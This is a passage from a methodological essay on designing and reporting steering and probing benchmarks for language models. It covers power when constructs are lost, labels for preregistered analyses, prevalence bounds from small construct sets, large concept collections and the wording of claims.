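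A steering benchmark can lose constructs in the same way, and the reason for the loss may matter more than the number lost. Suppose steering made the model produce unreadable text for two of the 33 constructs, leaving them without a valid steering effect, and these two had the highest probe accuracies. Across the other 31, the Spearman correlation is 0.45, which counts as support under the sample decision rule. The team still knows the probe accuracies of the two missing constructs, so it can recompute the correlation using extreme values for their steering effects.

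| Treatment of the two lost constructs (illustrative) | Spearman correlation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.45 | Support |
| Given the two largest steering effects | 0.54 | Support |
| Given the two smallest steering effects | 0.20 | Evidence against |

Losing two constructs could reverse the conclusion. The last row is a worst case, but it is plausible here because steering damaged both constructs. The team should report how many constructs it drew, replaced, lost and analysed, with a reason for each loss. It should also separate constructs with no valid measurement from those with a valid effect close to zero, which belong in the analysis.

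### Recalculating power without the observed effect

Losing constructs also reduces power. A team can recalculate power by updating only the number of constructs and the measurement noise, and keeping the original plan's value for the smallest correlation that matters. Neither update uses the observed correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect.

Suppose 27 of the 33 constructs remain, and both measurements have a reliability of 0.85 instead of the expected 0.94. By the Fisher approximation, power to detect a true correlation of 0.50 falls from about 80 to about 60 per cent. Restoring power to about 80 per cent would take 42 constructs, so the team could add the next 15 from its shuffled list. It should decide whether to add them before calculating the correlation, or it will be tempted to do so only when the result is disappointing.

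Naboulsi registered the prediction that post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, would increase invented references most in the situations most likely to elicit them. Data from 12 versions of open models did not show this pattern, but the study had only 73 per cent power to detect the registered effect. Naboulsi then added three more versions named in the registration, which raised power to 83 per cent. The result was again null, with an estimate slightly in the opposite direction. Both power figures are for the registered effect, so the small observed effect didn't lower them.

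If each version were an independent observation and a positive result at either point would have counted, testing at 12 versions and again at 15 would raise the false-positive rate from 5 per cent to about 7 per cent. This does not affect Naboulsi's conclusion, because neither test gave a positive result.

The extra versions did change a different finding. When asked for citations, the three original base models, which had no post-training, invented fewer references, but the added base model invented more. The original three could easily have agreed by chance. Naboulsi therefore dropped the claim that asking for citations makes base models invent fewer references, but kept the claim that it makes post-trained models invent more.

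### Labelling each analysis

Teams usually run many more analyses than they planned. Shalev Merin's appendix lists every analysis with its status and outcome, using four main labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example from Shalev Merin |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registered | Thresholds and possible verdicts frozen before the run | First test for an unwritten a + b: 0.118 against a threshold of 0.15, so "unclear" |
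| Rule before running | Thought of after earlier results, but with a rule for reading its own result written first | Ranking a + b against other combinations of the numbers, which weakened the claim |
| Exploratory | Decision rule in the code before the data, but no frozen plan | Reading a copied digit from prompts that differ in one token |
| Pilot | Run to choose a design, with no decision rule | Finding where a model uses a country it never names |

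"Rule before running" is useful because many analyses fall between planned and exploratory. For example, if a reviewer asks for a check, the team can write down what would count as a bad result before running it. This protects against reinterpreting the check afterward, but not against choosing it because of what earlier results suggested.

Even the label "pre-registered" needs context. After the first test for a + b narrowly missed its threshold of 0.15, Shalev Merin registered a second study with a threshold of 0.025. The word problems in the second study passed but would have failed the original threshold. Shalev Merin says that the new threshold came after the first result, which readers could not have learned from the label alone.

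Chen added each outcome below its rule without editing the rule. Under one rule, Chen would conclude that the middle-token shortcut had distorted the ranking of units if scores on the stored texts correlated more strongly with the shortcut than with scores on the new texts. The correlations were 0.51 with the shortcut and 0.73 with the new scores, so Chen reported harm to the ranking as "not shown", which made the finding less dramatic. Chen later applied the rule to artificial rankings and found that it detected harm only when the shortcut made up at least 60 per cent of the mixture. A team could run that check before registering the rule.

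Chen also lists the analyses that were not preregistered, and a planned test of a current language model that never took place. Chen's abstract marks one of its main comparisons as post hoc. Cacioli was less careful in the abstract. The registered test of whether the compressed scale affects the models' answers failed because the questions were too easy for steering to change the answers. An exploratory version with harder questions found an effect in early layers. The abstract presents this effect as one of three main findings without mentioning the failed test.

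Reporting a failed prediction in the main text can improve a paper's claims. Jiang and Zhang predicted that at least three of four other measures would agree with their probe about which units mattered, with an overlap above 0.4. The overlap was between 0.07 and 0.15 in all seven models, not far above the 0.05 expected by chance. They concluded that the units identified as important depend on the measure, and limited their claims to their probe.

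They judged another of their predictions more leniently. They had predicted a correlation below −0.3 between two of the measures, and they write that this held in Mamba-2, the newer version of the architecture. The correlation was about −0.44 in two of the three Mamba-2 models, but −0.28 in the smallest, which does not meet the threshold. Applying the registered threshold literally would have avoided the ambiguity.

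In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that studies disagree about whether capable models come to represent the world in the same way because the studies compare models by criteria of different strictness. They also prove theorems about which criteria independently trained models should meet. Preregistered tests confirmed the main predictions in the two simple models covered by the theorems, but results on ordinary trained networks contradicted several of the same predictions. They report both outcomes in the same sentence of the introduction.

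Those networks don't satisfy the theorems' assumptions, so the failures don't disprove the theorems, but the failures do limit how much the theory explains about real models. A plan should therefore name the systems to which a theory is supposed to apply, because otherwise a team can blame every failure on an unmet assumption.

Xu and Chen reclassified all the results of their fourth study as descriptive because they had departed from their plan. The study tested whether a harness search works worse when one answer is much more common than the other in the data it learns from. Estimated success on the rarer answer was lower with an 80:20 split than with a 50:50 split in all four test comparisons. But Xu and Chen had not committed the "render hashes", presumably fingerprints of the exact text sent to the model, before the first replication run, and they recorded this deviation after they knew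 the results.

Nothing in their account suggests that the inputs changed, but outsiders could no longer verify them, and an earlier input error had started the project. A benchmark team could decide in advance which lapses would make the whole study lose its confirmatory status and which would affect only one construct. For example, losing the record of the operating point would affect all 33 constructs, while a missing prompt file for formality would affect only that construct.

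### Public registries and private repositories

Some teams freeze their plan in a public registry, and others in their own code repository. In a repository, each saved version (a commit) has its own hash. The hash shows whether the files have changed since that version, but it doesn't prove when the team wrote them. A registry's date comes from an outside organization, while a commit's date normally comes from the author's computer, and the author can set it to any value or rewrite the history before publishing.

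| | Public registry | Commit in the team's own repository |
|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | The plan existed by the registry's date | The files match the recorded hash |
| What it is good for | A short plan that outsiders can find | Exact prompts, code and frequent small changes |
| How a team can game it | Run the study first, register several plans and cite one, or write a vague plan | All of these, and also backdate or replace commits |

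Among the seven studies, Shalev Merin froze plans in commits, while Naboulsi and Cacioli used OSF. Cacioli's paper gives two different OSF addresses for the registration. Chen says the preregistration file will appear with the code on publication, and until then readers have to take the rules and their dates on trust. A team should link directly to the frozen version.

Xu and Chen report, to the second, when they froze each of their first three studies. The fourth, which they registered on OSF, was the one that lost its confirmatory status. An outside date stamp shows that a plan existed, but the team still has to carry out each step.

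A public registration and a repository work best together. The team can put the hash of its repository version into a short public registration, which records the date and identifies the exact version of every prompt and line of code. After an amendment, the team registers the new hash with a note of what it had already seen.

Neither record rules out a secret pilot, so a prediction about an unreleased model is the better safeguard. Xu and Chen say another group met a stronger standard than their own by confirming its findings on the first eligible model released after it fixed its plan.

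## What can be concluded when only a few constructs are available

A team sometimes can't add constructs, because each one needs expert-written prompts and human raters or because the class has only a few members. Preregistration doesn't increase the number of constructs, but a team with six can still answer some questions, mainly those whose answers don't depend on how constructs differ from one another.

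### Existence claims and counterexamples

One case is enough to show that something is possible. Fries and Maris (2021), in *What to do if N is two?*, make this point by asking how many talking dogs a journal should require before it publishes a report that a dog can talk. Laboratories that record from monkeys' brains are customarily expected to use two animals. Fries and Maris argue that the second monkey adds very little to what we can conclude about monkeys in general, so journals should accept careful studies of one.

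Similarly, the six-construct team can show that steering can change formality in its model. With 500 items, an observed effect of 0.10 has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.06 to 0.14, which is a precise causal estimate for that construct and kind of prompt.

If the team picks the construct after seeing all six results, it has to correct for having run six tests. When no construct has a real effect, six independent tests at the 5 per cent level will produce at least one significant result 26 per cent of the time. The team can keep this rate to at most 5 per cent by testing each construct at a threshold of 0.05/6, or by running a single fixed-effect test on the pooled items at 0.05 instead. *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) explains that the null hypothesis of such a test is that no unit has an effect, so rejecting it supports the claim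 that at least one does.

A single construct can also refute a universal claim. If one construct has a probe accuracy of 0.95 and a negligible steering effect, then it is false that every readable construct can be steered, even if the team chose that construct by hand. The effect has to be demonstrably small, not just non-significant. An observed effect of 0.01 on 500 items has an interval from about −0.03 to 0.05, which is sufficient if the smallest effect that matters is 0.10. This result would not refute the weaker claim that readable constructs tend to be steerable, since a tendency allows exceptions.

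When steering fails, it is hard to show that the construct is responsible and not the steering recipe. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested about 100 fears, such as a fear of marriage, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Following an earlier recipe, they calculated each steering direction from the activations at one of the formatting tokens that end every prompt, and steered about 10 per cent of the fears successfully. With a different formatting token, they steered about 75 per cent. A team that had tried only the first token could easily have published a false counterexample to the claim that every readable construct can be steered. A safe claim would be limited to the recipe tested, such as "this method, at the operating points we tried, does not steer every readable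 construct".

### The defence of small-N designs

In *Small is beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) defend studies that make a very large number of measurements on a few people. In such a small-N design, each participant is a complete experiment, so a paper with four participants reports one result and three replications. Hermann Ebbinghaus worked out how quickly people forget by testing only himself, and his result has held up for more than a century. Smith and Little admit that people remember the successes, but they argue that having a single participant didn't prevent this discovery.

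They also simulated a response-time experiment in which some people show an interaction between two factors and others don't. With four participants and 400 responses per condition, tests on each participant detected the interaction more than 90 per cent of the time. A conventional test on the group's averages had close to 100 per cent power when all four showed the interaction, but only about 30 per cent when any of them lacked it, because averaging hid the differences between participants.

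*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* is much stricter about small samples than Smith and Little are. The tutorial argues that underpowered studies mostly produce negative findings and false positives, and it makes no exception for expensive research. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the tutorial is about effects in a population, whereas Smith and Little seek statistical power within each individual. They also recommend larger samples when the goal is to estimate population parameters or when each individual can supply only limited data.

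A steering benchmark meets several of their conditions. The team can run thousands of prompts per construct, and a model with fixed weights doesn't get tired or learn between prompts. Vision researchers reduce differences between observers by adjusting image contrast to each person's threshold, and comparing steering directions at an equal side effect serves a similar purpose. However, a language model's rating of sycophancy is a much weaker measurement than a visual threshold.

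The defence covers any result that each construct can show by itself. Billa's finding that arithmetic is easiest to steer at the layers where it is most readable is one such result, and each further construct family replicates it. The defence doesn't cover a correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect across constructs, because each construct supplies only one point. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* limits a related method in the same way, to effects that researchers can measure within an individual.

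### When the effect holds for every construct

Authors with a small construct set often write that an effect "held for every construct". If the constructs are a random sample, that result sets a lower limit on how common the effect is in the class. When a share γ of a large class shows the effect, the probability that all K sampled constructs show it is γᴷ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for γ gives the one-sided 95 per cent bound:

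γ = 0.05^(1/K)

For six constructs, the bound is 0.61, so six successes in six support the claim that more than about 61 per cent of the class shows the effect. If steering failed on one construct in five, 26 per cent of six-construct studies would still have no failures.

Fries and Maris use a version that allows for false positives. If each construct's test has a 5 per cent false-positive rate and never misses a real effect, the probability that all K tests succeed is (0.05 + 0.95γ)ᴷ. They assume perfect sensitivity because assuming a lower sensitivity would raise the bound without any new evidence. The direction of the effect also has to be the same in every case and fixed in advance.

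| Result | Share of the class, at least | Allowing for false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 2 | 22% | 18% |
| 5 in 6 | 42% | 39% |
| 6 in 6 | 61% | 59% |
| 23 in 24 | 82% | 81% |
| 24 in 24 | 88% | 88% |
| 59 in 59 | 95% | 95% |

The number of constructs matters more than a perfect record. Nineteen successes in 24 support the same claim as six in six, that at least 61 per cent of a class shows the effect. To claim at least 95 per cent, a team needs 59 successes in 59, or 62 in 62 with the correction for false positives.

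The bound is tighter for a small class. Suppose the team draws six constructs at random from a class of eight, and steering works on all six. If steering failed on two of the eight, the draw would miss both with probability 1/28, so the result supports the conclusion that steering works on at least seven. If the team instead picked the six because earlier researchers had steered them, the calculation gives no bound.

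Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, use the same model to estimate the share with a full range of uncertainty. With a flat prior and six successes in six, there is a 95 per cent probability that the share exceeds about 63 per cent. They define the share as the proportion that would pass the particular test used, because a less sensitive test would miss weak effects.

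The share can be large even if the average effect is zero. In one of their simulations, 50 participants each had a positive or negative effect drawn from a distribution centred on zero, and 32 of them showed a significant effect. The estimated share was 62 per cent, with an interval from 47 to 76 per cent. A steering method that helps some constructs and has the opposite effect on others would look useless in an analysis of the average, but an analysis of the share would detect its effects.

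### Three concepts in three models

Sadeghi and Becker base their claims closely on evidence from three concepts: truthfulness, sentiment and "unknown", meaning that the model can't reach a correct answer. For truthfulness and sentiment, they built a series of directions running from one that separates the classes well to the mean difference, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. The best direction for probing was never the best for steering. For truthfulness, the best probing direction had 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's steering effect.

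This result is a counterexample to the assumption that a good probe direction is also the best steering direction, so it doesn't need many concepts. Their advice is also limited to checking how well a probe direction steers before reusing it. They were right not to go further. Steering towards the third concept, "unknown", makes a model decline to answer more often, and in two of the three models the probe direction did this about as well as the mean difference.

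Sadeghi and Becker repeated the main comparison at ten depths in each model, and the expected pattern appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They present this count as a check on their choice of layer. The 60 results cover only two concepts. Even if both were random draws and counted as successes, the lower bound on the share of constructs showing the pattern would be 22 per cent, compared with more than 92 per cent for 59 successes among 60 independent constructs.

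They held to thresholds they could have quietly relaxed. One hypothesis required an intermediate direction to steer at least 10 per cent better than the mean difference. For truthfulness, the largest gain was 9.6 per cent, so they reported a failure. For sentiment, the gains were 27 to 56 per cent, but in a control that used the same texts for probing and steering, they disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. They attribute most of the apparent gain to the difference in texts.

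They also made the kind of quantitative prediction that Smith and Little recommend. They predicted the whole steering curve from the angle between each direction and the mean difference, and from the strength each direction could reach at the allowed side effect. The prediction put the best steering directions in the right region in all six combinations of model and concept, and its correlation with the measured curve was between 0.91 and 1.00. Smooth curves of similar shape always correlate highly, so the errors in size are more informative, and a few concepts were enough to find where the theory is inaccurate. For truthfulness in Gemma, they predicted that the probe-like direction would have 0.33 times the effect of the mean difference, but they measured 0.64 times.

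*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compares ten ways of locating a concept in four models, using six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. The researchers chose these partly because earlier work had studied them. The paper's conclusions need different amounts of evidence. Six concepts are enough to show that no method consistently beats prompting, because that takes only one exception per method. The claim that curved representations compete with the best methods "when applicable" rests on two concepts, days and years, because the curve-fitting method requires values with an order. The finding that flat, offset regions of the activations steer more reliably than single directions comes from six hand-picked concepts and may not hold for others, such as refusal or sycophancy.

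### More constructs on the same budget

The cheapest improvement is to use fewer items per construct and spend the savings on more constructs. Suppose setting up a construct costs as much as running 100 items, as in an earlier illustration. The budget for six constructs with 500 items each would pay for 18 constructs with 100 items each. If steering worked on all 18, the bound would rise from 61 to 85 per cent. Power to detect a true correlation of 0.50 would rise from about 16 to about 50 per cent, by the Fisher approximation.

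This trade has a limit when each construct needs its own test. At the earlier noise level, a true steering effect of 0.20 reaches significance 98 per cent of the time with 100 items but only about half the time with 25, so many real successes would look like failures.

### Collections with hundreds of concepts

Language models can now write the labelled texts, which removes much of the cost of setting up a construct. For *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) sampled 500 concepts per task from descriptions of sparse autoencoder units in two Gemma models. GPT-4o mini wrote responses that expressed each concept, and the Gemma model wrote ordinary responses for contrast. The training set has 144 examples per concept, each costing less than $0.00006, so the training texts for 500 concepts cost less than five dollars. Producing and scoring steered answers is the larger expense.

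AxBench measures how well a method detects each concept and how well it steers towards it, the same two measurements as in the six-construct example. With 500 independent concepts, an observed correlation of 0.50 would have an interval from 0.43 to 0.56. However, AxBench uses five of the ten instructions for each concept to choose the steering strength, so the final steering score comes from only the other five. If the prompts were as noisy as those of Jin and colleagues, who used the same kind of score, the noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.50 to an observed one of about 0.36. A team could correct for this reduction with a good estimate of the noise.

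It is harder to say what population such concepts represent. The 500 are a sample of the concepts that one sparse autoencoder learned at one layer of one model, limited to those an automated system could describe. Every concept is on the list because some unit responds to it, so properties that the model doesn't represent are probably missing. Their absence narrows the range of readability and could weaken the correlation. A broad tendency such as sycophancy may not correspond to any single unit, and then no sample from the list would include it.

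In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) decided against the AxBench list because many of its concepts were too specific, such as "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems". They wrote 150 concepts of their own, 50 at each of three levels: surface features such as emojis, conversational behaviours such as asking a clarifying question, and broad traits such as a persona. In Gemma-2-2B, steering by the mean difference succeeded in 12 per cent of attempts for the surface features, 30 per cent for the behaviours and 27 per cent for the broad traits, averaged over many strengths. Changing only the mix of levels could therefore more than double the overall success rate.

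Davarmanesh and colleagues used 512 concepts from earlier work, in five classes of roughly 100 each. The table shows the share of concepts they steered successfully with two fixed formatting tokens, and with a rule that selects, at each layer, the token that draws most on the phrase introducing the concept.

| Class | Token from the earlier recipe | Another fixed token | Selected token |
|---|---|---|---|
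| Fears | 10.3% | 74.5% | 72.7% |
| People who love a certain place | 20.0% | 76.7% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 62.5% | 46.4% | 62.7% |
| Experts in a field | 54.7% | 36.3% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% |
| Average | 49.3% | 61.3% | 78.2% |

With two further changes, Davarmanesh and colleagues steered about 95 per cent of the 512 concepts. This is strong evidence about fears, moods and the other three classes, but weaker evidence about a sixth class. Under the earlier recipe, the differences between classes imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.45, so for estimating an average across classes of this kind, the 512 concepts give only about as much information as 11 independent ones. With the selected token, the classes differ less, and the same concepts are equivalent to about 50 independent ones. Five classes are too few to estimate either number well, so the results for each class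 are more informative than the average.

### Predictions for new constructs

A team with few constructs can learn more from them by predicting a specific pattern. For example, it could study its six pilot constructs, write down which three of six new constructs will be easiest to steer, and only then measure the new ones. A random guess would pick the right three one time in 20. The new constructs should still come from a list rather than be handpicked, because a correct prediction shows very little if the team chose three obvious successes and three obvious failures.

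Fan and colleagues ran a larger test of a prediction rule on held-out concepts. They steered a model for a few tokens, compared its activations with those of an unsteered run, and trained a classifier to predict whether the finished answer would show too little of the concept, succeed or become incoherent. For steering by the mean difference, the classifier scored about 0.80 on concepts from the training set and 0.72 on new ones, on a scale where random guessing gets at most about 0.33 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The score on new concepts is the relevant one for a claim about untested concepts. Because the classifier needs the start of each steered answer as input, its scores can't show whether readability alone predicts success.

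Such evidence takes a lot of computation to produce. Fan and colleagues generated 1.4 million steered answers and had a language model label them. A small team can instead make a few predictions about new constructs and test only those constructs, and even a wrong prediction is informative.

### Pooling laboratories and fitting hierarchical models

Fries and Maris suggest that several laboratories share the work on exceptionally important questions. If five teams each tested a different six constructs from one list, with 500 items per construct, they would have 30 constructs and about 80 per cent power to detect a true correlation of 0.50. If all five tested the same six, they would learn how reproducible the measurements are but would still have only six constructs.

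The teams need one protocol for prompts, operating points and scoring, or differences between laboratories could create or hide a correlation. Removing those differences in the analysis reduces the power to about 74 per cent, which is a small loss. Every laboratory could also test the same extra construct, to measure how much their results differ. The main difficulty is coordination, including an agreement to pool the results regardless of the outcome.

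A hierarchical model estimates each construct's effect together with the spread of effects across the class. It moves noisy estimates towards the average, an adjustment called shrinkage. With 25 items per construct and a spread of 0.20, the invented effect of 0.48 for sentiment would move to about 0.42. With 500 items it would barely change. These models therefore help most when a team has many constructs with few items each.

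Six constructs provide little information about the spread of effects. Suppose the six effects have a standard deviation of 0.20 and item noise is negligible. Both illustrative priors below are half-normal distributions, which allow only positive values.

| Prior scale for the spread | Estimate with 6 constructs (95% interval) | Estimate with 24 constructs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 (0.11 to 0.27) | 0.19 |
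| 1 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.60) | 0.21 |

The team would expect new constructs to behave much like the old ones under the first prior, but couldn't rule out enormous differences under the second. Smith and Little add that conclusions about individuals come to depend on the assumed shape of the population, and six constructs can't show whether effects follow a bell curve or fall into two groups. A hierarchical model is still reasonable if the team reports the result under more than one prior.

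### Wording for authors and reviewers

The sentences in the second column are the strongest that each design permits. Their numbers are illustrative.

| Design and result | Strongest permitted sentence | Overclaim to strike out |
|---|---|---|
| One construct, 500 items | "Steering shifted formality by 0.10 (0.06 to 0.14) in this model, on prompts of this kind." | "Writing style can be steered." |
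| One readable construct with a negligible steering effect | "High probe accuracy does not guarantee that this method can steer a construct." | "Readability and steerability are unrelated." |
| Six hand-picked constructs, all steered | "Steering worked on all six constructs we tested." | "Steering works across behavioural constructs." |
| Six constructs drawn at random, all steered | "The result supports success on more than about 60% of the listed class." | "Steering works reliably for this class." |
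| Six constructs, correlation of 0.93 that depends on one of them | "The correlation was 0.93 across these six and −0.02 without sentiment." | "Probe accuracy predicts steerability." |
| Six constructs, correlation of 0.10 | "The interval runs from −0.77 to 0.84, so the study can't tell whether the two are related." | "No correlation was found." |
| Two concepts at 30 combinations of layer and model | "The pattern was consistent across layers and models for these two concepts." | "Sixty tests confirm the pattern." |
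| 500 concepts sampled from a machine-made list | "The correlation was 0.50 (0.43 to 0.56) for concepts on this list, in this model." | "Readable concepts are easier to steer." |
| 512 concepts in five classes | "Success ranged from 63% to 99% across the five classes." | "Most concepts can be steered." |
| Six new constructs, predictions fixed in advance | "The rule picked the three most steerable of six new constructs, which guessing would do once in 20 times." | "We can predict which constructs will steer." |
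| Five laboratories, 30 constructs from one list | "Under this protocol, the correlation across the listed class was 0.50 (0.17 to 0.73)." | "Five laboratories independently confirmed the correlation." |
| Hierarchical model of six constructs | "The estimated spread was 0.17 under one prior and 0.24 under a wider one." | "The model corrects for the small number of constructs." |
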